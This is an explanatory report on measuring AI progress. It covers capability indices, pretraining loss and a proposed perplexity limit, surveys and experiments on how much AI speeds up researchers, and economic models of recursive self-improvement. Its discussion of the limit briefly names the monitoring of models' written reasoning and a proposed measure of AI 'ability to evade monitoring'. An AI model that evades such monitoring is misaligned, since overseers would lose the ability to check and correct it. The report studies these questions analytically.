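Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) applies this method to newer data and rescales the results, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites Epoch's estimate that the best models' scores rise by 16.6 points a year, or about one point every three weeks.

The scale has no natural zero, so GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Time horizons make the scores easier to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that their ability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. A year's progress, 0.55 units on their scale, corresponded to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

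A single number leaves out differences between models. Claude models scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test, than their overall ability predicted, and lower on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second pattern in benchmark scores, in which strong coding is combined with weaker vision and mathematics. Its author named this pattern "Claudiness".

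The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would stay the same. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

Epoch has since changed how it fits the index. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

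Companies can calculate their own versions of the index, as Anthropic does with AECI, and include models that outsiders cannot test. A model's score depends on which benchmarks and models go into the calculation, so a point on AECI, or on the ECI scores that OpenAI calculates itself, may not equal a point on the public index. A company's version is most useful for comparing models scored with that version.

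### The change of slope in 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the pace of progress across their long record and found one in April 2024, when the best models' yearly gain almost doubled, from 0.35 units to 0.69. But their method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, when they ran it on simulated data in which progress never sped up.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provides stronger evidence. It compared eight possible curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

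A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch tested the curves on data that hadn't been used to fit them. For ECI, Epoch first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and checked the curve's predictions for the following six months. It then added one more data point and repeated the test. Epoch judged the curve with the smallest average error to be the best.

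Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests. The most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

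The fourth measure came from WeirdML, in which a model writes code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. A single straight line fitted it best. Epoch suggests that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's restrictive conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in slope. The exception still deserves attention because solving machine-learning problems is closer to AI research than competition mathematics is.

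Two straight lines describe a single increase in speed, after which progress is steady. If each generation of AI sped up the next, progress would keep accelerating. Epoch could not rule this out, because several accelerating curves forecast almost as well as the two lines. It also warns that the three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are easy to grade automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

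AI assistance is an unlikely cause of the 2024 change, because coding agents were still poor. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the change came from OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve faster when the company introduced reasoning, and they then overtook their rivals and so set the trend for the whole industry. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If reasoning training reached the two companies at different times, each company's rate of improvement rose once, and Anthropic's increase is no more a sign of self-improvement than OpenAI's.

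### Loss as a measure of progress

A company measures pretraining loss by running a raw model on text it did not see in training and recording the probability the model assigned to each correct next fragment. The loss for one fragment is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. The average loss over the whole text is the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0.69 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

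In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that training loss reflects the source of a model's intelligence. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it, and Pachocki regards most other AI techniques as ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Loss also doesn't require people to keep writing harder questions, as benchmarks do.

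On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures for the log-perplexity of models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70.

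*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 of the models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the newer rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, compared with nearly three years at the older rate. The size of the speedup depends on how one fits the lines, and METR's range is four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

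The older rate is an odd baseline because it averages an early drop in loss with a long period of little change. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw therefore offers a less dramatic explanation for the bend. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The timing fits, because OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, OpenAI was catching up, and the steep part of the curve should not last.

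The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI split text into fragments differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code and the test text is code. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase questions whether this explains the bend. Ivanov found that loss on code, web text and other material correlated strongly across 19 models with downloadable weights, which also counts against Ord's explanation.

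Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it runs from the first Claude to the company's latest internal models. Each company uses its own test text and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's stayed flat, which we would expect from gw's explanation.

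### Should companies agree on a limit?

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross a limit until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone in that work, a successor to today's practice of monitoring models' written reasoning.

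Kaplan welcomed the openness but objected to using loss as the limit, mainly because loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. The report gives a similar comparison for OpenAI's models.

| Model | Log-perplexity (approximate) | Capability index |
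|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points in combined benchmark score, although their training loss is nearly the same. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3. A rule restricting models with a loss below 0.88 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3.

Kaplan also objects that companies could move the number by changing how they set up training or format the test. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch such a trick but worry about subtler ones.

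Honest measurements can also mislead, because companies split text differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per fragment. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, a company that splits the passage into 100 fragments will report 0.90, and one that splits it into 120 will report 0.75. Dividing the total by the number of characters would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test text.

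A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. If a company later broke the limit, it could apply all those unused methods at once and quickly catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

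Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in the best downloadable models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%) would have continued if loss could not have fallen below a fixed limit. Those models improved by 13.3 ECI points a year. Among the 19 downloadable reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores rose by 6.9 points a year at the same loss. The real share could be higher, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into other parts of development. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

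Pachocki had acknowledged that loss doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, and the proposal mentions "other measurements". So Kaplan's evidence is strong evidence against a limit based on loss alone, but not against a broader limit that includes loss. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as a start, though they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

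### Which measure says more about research ability?

Training loss suddenly began falling much faster with OpenAI's 2026 models. If loss closely tracked research ability, other measures of that ability should have started improving faster at the same time. Techkoll reports that neither ECI nor the METR Capability Index did. METR built its index for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which focuses on abilities relevant to AI research.

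In a note of 5 December, METR researchers suggested a possible reason for the mismatch. Models differ both in how well they predict the next fragment of text and in how well they use a long series of fragments to work through a problem. OpenAI's models may have relied on these two strengths to different degrees over time. Better reasoning could have kept the indices rising while loss stayed flat, and better pretraining could have become the main source of improvement in 2026.

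Research depends heavily on the ability to work through problems by writing out reasoning, especially in long jobs like debugging a training run. Training loss by design doesn't measure this ability, since writing out reasoning does not lower the loss. The capability index is therefore a better guide than loss to performance on well-specified research tasks. It includes what models learn from reinforcement learning, and it correlates well with METR's time horizons.

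Loss can still give an earlier warning, because a company knows it at the end of pretraining, before it can see what the model can do after reinforcement learning. But Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, research ability could rise a long way with no change in pretraining loss.

Pachocki expects the connection between loss and discovery to extend to AI research, and thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is possible as early as 2027. But forecasters cannot infer from a level of loss which abilities will come with it. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

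The index also doesn't capture some differences between models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on it, but Fable did much better on Epoch's tests of work done by Epoch staff.

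## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

When an AI agent's work passes a test, someone may still have to correct it or throw it away. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR measured how often this happens with code. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Some changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were too badly written to keep.

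Maintainers approved only about two thirds of a set of human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents also had just one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Many of the agents' rejected changes may have needed only a short revision.

In October 2026, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest in Anthropic's November comparison, with 49.1%.

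A maintainer's approval doesn't measure how much time the agent saved. Maintainers may accept a change that took longer to describe and review than it would have taken to write by hand, or reject one that needs only two minutes of editing. Measuring uplift requires comparing how long people take with and without AI.

### METR's experiments with developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's comparison of how fast developers worked with and without AI in early 2025, when coding tools were far weaker than they are now. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. If the developers had chosen, they would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, which would have made it look more helpful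 than it was.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is an uplift of 0.84 (1 / 1.19). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing the tasks, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The measured slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects so well that the models had little to add. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up matters more today, because many current estimates of uplift rely on people's own reports.

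METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers. Developers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of 1.22, and new recruits took 4% less, an uplift of 1.04. Both results were within the margin of error of no effect. By February 2026, when it published *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, METR no longer trusted these results. It thought the true uplift was probably higher, partly because developers had come to rely on AI so much that they were avoiding the experiment.

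Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

An experiment can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining six take 11 hours instead of 12, and METR measures a saving of only 8%.

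Agents also made it harder to time developers' work. A developer can start one agent on a bug, start another on a new feature, and answer email while both run. If the bug fix is finished two hours later, it isn't clear how much of that time the developer spent on it.

### What eight times as much code means

AI companies can see far more of their own work than METR could, but their published evidence comes mostly from usage records and staff surveys. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for the company's first four years, so the increase is unlikely to be part of an earlier trend.

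Claude's real share of the code is probably higher than 80%. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times everything an engineer merged that year. That would suggest engineers now write more code themselves, but one employee said in May that they hadn't written any for about five months. Anthropic says its records miss some of Claude's code and that the remainder includes files generated by ordinary software, which probably explains the discrepancy. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

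Neither figure measures how much faster researchers work with AI. Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

To see how large the overstatement could be, suppose writing code used to take 40% of an engineer's time and now takes none, while planning, meetings and checking take as long as before. The engineer gets 1.7 times as much done (1 / 0.6). If they merge eight times as much code, each finished piece of work must contain nearly five times as much code as before. Some of the extra code may be valuable, such as more thorough tests, but a lot of it would be code that nobody thought worth writing when it took a person's time. AI also helps with the other 60% of the job, so the true uplift could be well above 1.7, but we can't calculate it from the amount of code.

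A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes the same point about the share of code that AI writes. Its guess is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people "cheaply generate lots of very low value code". One reader found this surprising, since the measure counted only code that people had committed to relevant repositories, which is presumably worth something. But committed code can still be worth much less than the code engineers would have written first. Eight times as much code is worth 2.8 times as much if value grows with the square root of quantity, and only twice as much if it grows with the cube root.

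The quality of the code matters too. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though some disagree. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. Anthropic ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. If AI takes over some of the checking as well as the writing, uplift can grow without an increase in lines of code.

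### When researchers estimate their own uplift

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

The question asked about the kinds of projects they would have worked on even without AI. This wording matters because AI changes what people choose to do. In April, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. But no one was going to spend four years on it, so Anthropic didn't save four years of planned work.

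Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours, then spends the other 20 hours on side projects that would have taken 200 hours by hand. All of that week's work would have taken 240 hours without AI, which suggests an uplift of six, but the uplift on the planned work was two. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls both "current work acceleration" and the fraction of work that AI does "relatively useless", because neither accounts for how AI changes what a company works on.

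Anthropic's wording avoids the worst of this problem if respondents followed it. The company suspects that many didn't think carefully about such subtleties, and expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four.

METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how far off such estimates can be. The developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25, but the measured uplift was 0.84, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, their fourfold gain would shrink to about 2.7. There is no strong reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much better tools, but the trial shows that experienced developers can think AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

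Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises another objection, that a real fourfold gain should have had bigger consequences. The post's guess is that AI progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast, while Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. These estimates are hard to reconcile if "four times as much output" means working four times as fast. But it may mean something weaker, since a researcher who produces four times as many charts, scripts and small experiments doesn't necessarily make discoveries four times as fast.

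### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so agents were running for 3.1 hours for every hour that people worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

Fortune (2026) misread this as agents producing "more than three days of research output" per human day. The figure measures agents' running time, so an agent that spends all night failing to fix a bug adds a full workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly interprets the number as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. Running time can also understate what agents do, since an agent that finishes a three-hour job in 20 minutes adds only 20 minutes.

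By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI. More than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the rise may come from researchers switching to more expensive models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

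OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These answers are still opinions, but the question makes people compare the agents with something whose value they know. If 60 people with agents get as much done as 100 without them, each person is 1.7 times as productive. The uplift would be lower if the last 40 people on a team of 100 each contribute less than the first 60, which is likely when they all share the same chips. It would be higher if respondents assumed they could still use older agents. The lower figure for computing power suggests that researchers find chips harder to replace than colleagues.

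In interviews, researchers complained of "AI slop" and credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. One such insight could be worth more than thousands of hours of routine coding, but measures based on hours, dollars or agent-workdays would miss that difference.

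### How often agents succeed, and at what

OpenAI has estimated how often agents finish a researcher's task without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The uplift from a given success rate depends on how much time people spend delegating. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs 15 minutes to explain it to an agent and 30 minutes to check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a 23% success rate, the task takes an average of three hours and four minutes, slightly longer than doing it alone. At 46%, the average falls to two hours and 22 minutes, an uplift of 1.27. This calculation is pessimistic because a failed attempt often produces something useful and many agents succeed after a short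 correction, but it shows how a steady rise in reliability can bring no benefit for a while and then a large one.

Success rates also vary greatly with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% when writing code to serve models to users. In the same three-hour example, the uplift would be about 2.2 for monitoring and about 1.0 for serving code, so a researcher who knows these rates will delegate the monitoring and write the serving code themselves.

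Because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, the trend in agents' success rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a company first delegates equal numbers of monitoring and serving tasks, and agents succeed at 52% of them. Researchers then learn what agents are good at, and monitoring grows to 80% of what they delegate. The success rate rises to 68%, even though the agents haven't improved.

Success rates can also understate progress. As agents improve, researchers trust them with harder tasks, so the success rate may stay flat or even fall while the agents get better at every kind of task. Sorting tasks by how long they would take a person, as OpenAI does, only partly solves this, because it groups three hours of watching a training run with three hours of writing serving code.

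OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so we can't attribute the whole doubling to greater ability. Some of it surely does come from greater ability, because models also improved on fixed tests over those months. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could calculate the success rate for each kind of task, then average the rates using March's mix of tasks for both months. In the example above, that would give 52% both times. Better still, it could give a sample of the March tasks to the October agents.

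In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The omitted tasks are likely to include a lot of open-ended research, where agents are weaker. OpenAI changed the method for the November comparison, so the two reports don't form a single series.

Anthropic reports much higher success rates, but uses a different measure. In May, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and counted one as a success if Claude had clearly done what the user asked without needing corrections. Anthropic doesn't sort those sessions by how long the tasks would take a person, and it notes that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term.

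### Which evidence says most about uplift?

The table ranks the four kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness as a measure of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | METR's random assignment of tasks | Developers avoid working without AI, and results go out of date |
| Task success | OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks | Leaves out time spent explaining and checking, and the tasks change |
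| Self-report | Anthropic's median estimate of 4× | People can be wrong even about whether AI helps |
| Activity | 8× as much code, or 3.1 agent-workdays | Counts worthless work the same as valuable work |

Task success rates rank above self-reports here because an outsider could check them against the records, whereas nobody can check what a researcher would have produced in a month without AI. The reverse order would also be reasonable, since survey respondents estimate uplift directly, while a success rate covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate.

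Together, these figures suggest that researchers at the leading companies get roughly 1.5 to 3 times as much done with AI. The lower end is close to the value OpenAI's researchers put on their agents, and the upper end is near Anthropic's survey result after correcting for overconfidence. The estimate is loose because the agents have improved since the survey in March, and because METR's more rigorous experiments studied open-source developers rather than AI researchers.

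Developing better measures would help more than debating the current ones. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. They propose measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track.

One measure is how researchers divide their time. If agents take over coding, people should spend fewer hours on it and more on choosing experiments and checking results. The hours spent on each task would also show where the next bottleneck is and, through Amdahl's law, how much it limits uplift.

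How researchers spend their time can change for other reasons, though. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. The company attributes the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. This share should rise if companies buy computing power for agents instead of hiring people, but it would also rise if a company trained a bigger model, so it is weak evidence by itself. In a post also titled *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the researchers acknowledge that no single measure tracks automation perfectly and suggest combining several to offset their individual weaknesses.

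In September, Anthropic proposed three measures: how much of its AI research AI does, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Only the first comes close to measuring uplift, but like the code figures, it leaves out how much more researchers get done with AI. Anthropic estimated that Claude led a quarter of the research in August, which could be true whether researchers were getting 1.3 times or five times as much done. The third measure could help explain a lower uplift than expected, since agents can't run more experiments without more chips.

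None of these proposals replaces an experiment, but companies could run one that avoids METR's recruitment problem. When a new model is ready for internal use, a company could give it to a random half of its research teams for the first few weeks while the others keep using the previous model. Nobody would have to work without AI. Each experiment would measure only the gain from one model to the next, but the company could combine the gains from several releases into a longer record. It would still have to judge what each team had achieved, and a few weeks is a short time for research.

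Public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI has called for companies to be required to track publicly their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. How much the public learns will depend partly on what those evaluators are allowed to publish. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

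## How does faster research work become faster AI progress?

If every researcher at an AI company gets three times as much done, the company's models won't necessarily improve three times as fast. Some parts of research don't speed up, experiments need chips as well as people, and good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists have started to estimate these effects, but their results leave open whether AI-driven progress would fade or keep accelerating by itself.

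### The parts that stay slow

If AI does a fraction *f* of a job instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speedup of the whole job to

1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating 50% of the work can therefore at most double the pace. At 80% the limit is a factor of 5, and at 95% it is 20. The last few per cent matter a lot, because going from 95% to 97.5% raises the limit from 20 to 40.

Experiments are one of the parts that may stay slow. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, including five weeks of waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does everything else instantly, the project takes five weeks, so each researcher can do four times as many projects, which need four times as much chip time. If the company's chips were already busy, the experiments have to queue, and the company may finish no more projects than before.

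Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

### Labour and computing power

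Economists often describe research as the product of two inputs, labour *L* (the thinking done by people and AI) and experiment compute *K*. The simplest formula that makes both count is called Cobb-Douglas:

research output = *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. If both inputs matter equally, γ is one half and output is the square root of *K* × *L*. Four times the labour on the same chips then doubles research output, and a hundred times the labour raises it tenfold.

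At the other extreme, labour and compute cannot replace each other at all. If every experiment needs one week of a researcher's time and a fixed amount of chip time, hiring more researchers without buying more chips does not increase the number of experiments.

A more general formula covers both cases:

research output = (γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 when they can't replace each other, and the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. The table shows how much research output grows when labour increases and the chips stay the same, with labour and chips weighted equally.

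| Labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1× | 1.6× | 2× | 2.3× |
| 10× | 1× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 1× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |

The numbers in the σ = 0.5 column match Amdahl's law for a job where AI speeds up half the work. Output can at most double, however much labour the company adds. Any σ below 1 limits output in this way, so it matters a great deal whether the true value is above or below 1.

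### Can more thinking make up for fewer chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in that period. The more easily a company can replace people with chips, the more its number of chips per employee should rise in response. The companies bought far more chips, and the estimate of σ was about 2.6.

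Whitfill and Wu then considered that experiments may have to grow along with the models, because researchers may learn little about a huge model from an experiment on a tiny one. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. Such experiments had become more expensive relative to wages, and they estimated σ at −0.1. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

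If σ is above 1, a runaway acceleration is possible on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is below 1, it would require ideas to get so much easier to find as methods improve that progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight, because they rest on 27 yearly observations, many of them partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also relied on a news report about OpenAI to assume that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either value of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both values could be wrong.

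The evidence on this question is still mixed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, notes that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. That is one reason to think small experiments can stand in for large ones, though it is unclear how many research questions allow this.

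Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly give some teams more labour and others more chips. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The median answers in OpenAI's staff survey suggest that losing 40% of a team's headcount would hurt as much as losing 30% of its computing power. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, this implies a weight of about 0.59 on compute and 0.41 on labour. These weights are only a rough guide, since people were guessing about moderate losses to one team, and their answers are weak evidence of what a tenfold increase in labour would do for a whole company.

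### When each improvement pays for the next

If AI does all of the research, better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find more improvements. But each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows progress.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers' worth of ideas double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take only three papers and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates in the second because the number of researchers doubles each time while the number of papers needed grows by only half.

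For real research, they define *r* as the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Software" here covers everything except the chips, and a doubling means any improvement worth as much to AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. The condition for compounding is that *r* is greater than 1. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and *r* is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even that fizzle would improve software about thirtyfold in a year, so a company could see a dramatic burst of progress without any lasting acceleration.

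Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the past growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, its central estimates range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out many gains in capability. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers were also getting more chips when the historical gains were made. Chan and colleagues cite newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

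Growing computing power could inflate these estimates in another way. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, so part of their benefit comes from training bigger models. Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the necessary correction is small, and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a new model with three times the compute of the old one. With the previous year's methods, matching the new model would have taken 3.3 times as much compute as the new model used. At the old model's size, the new methods cut the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5.

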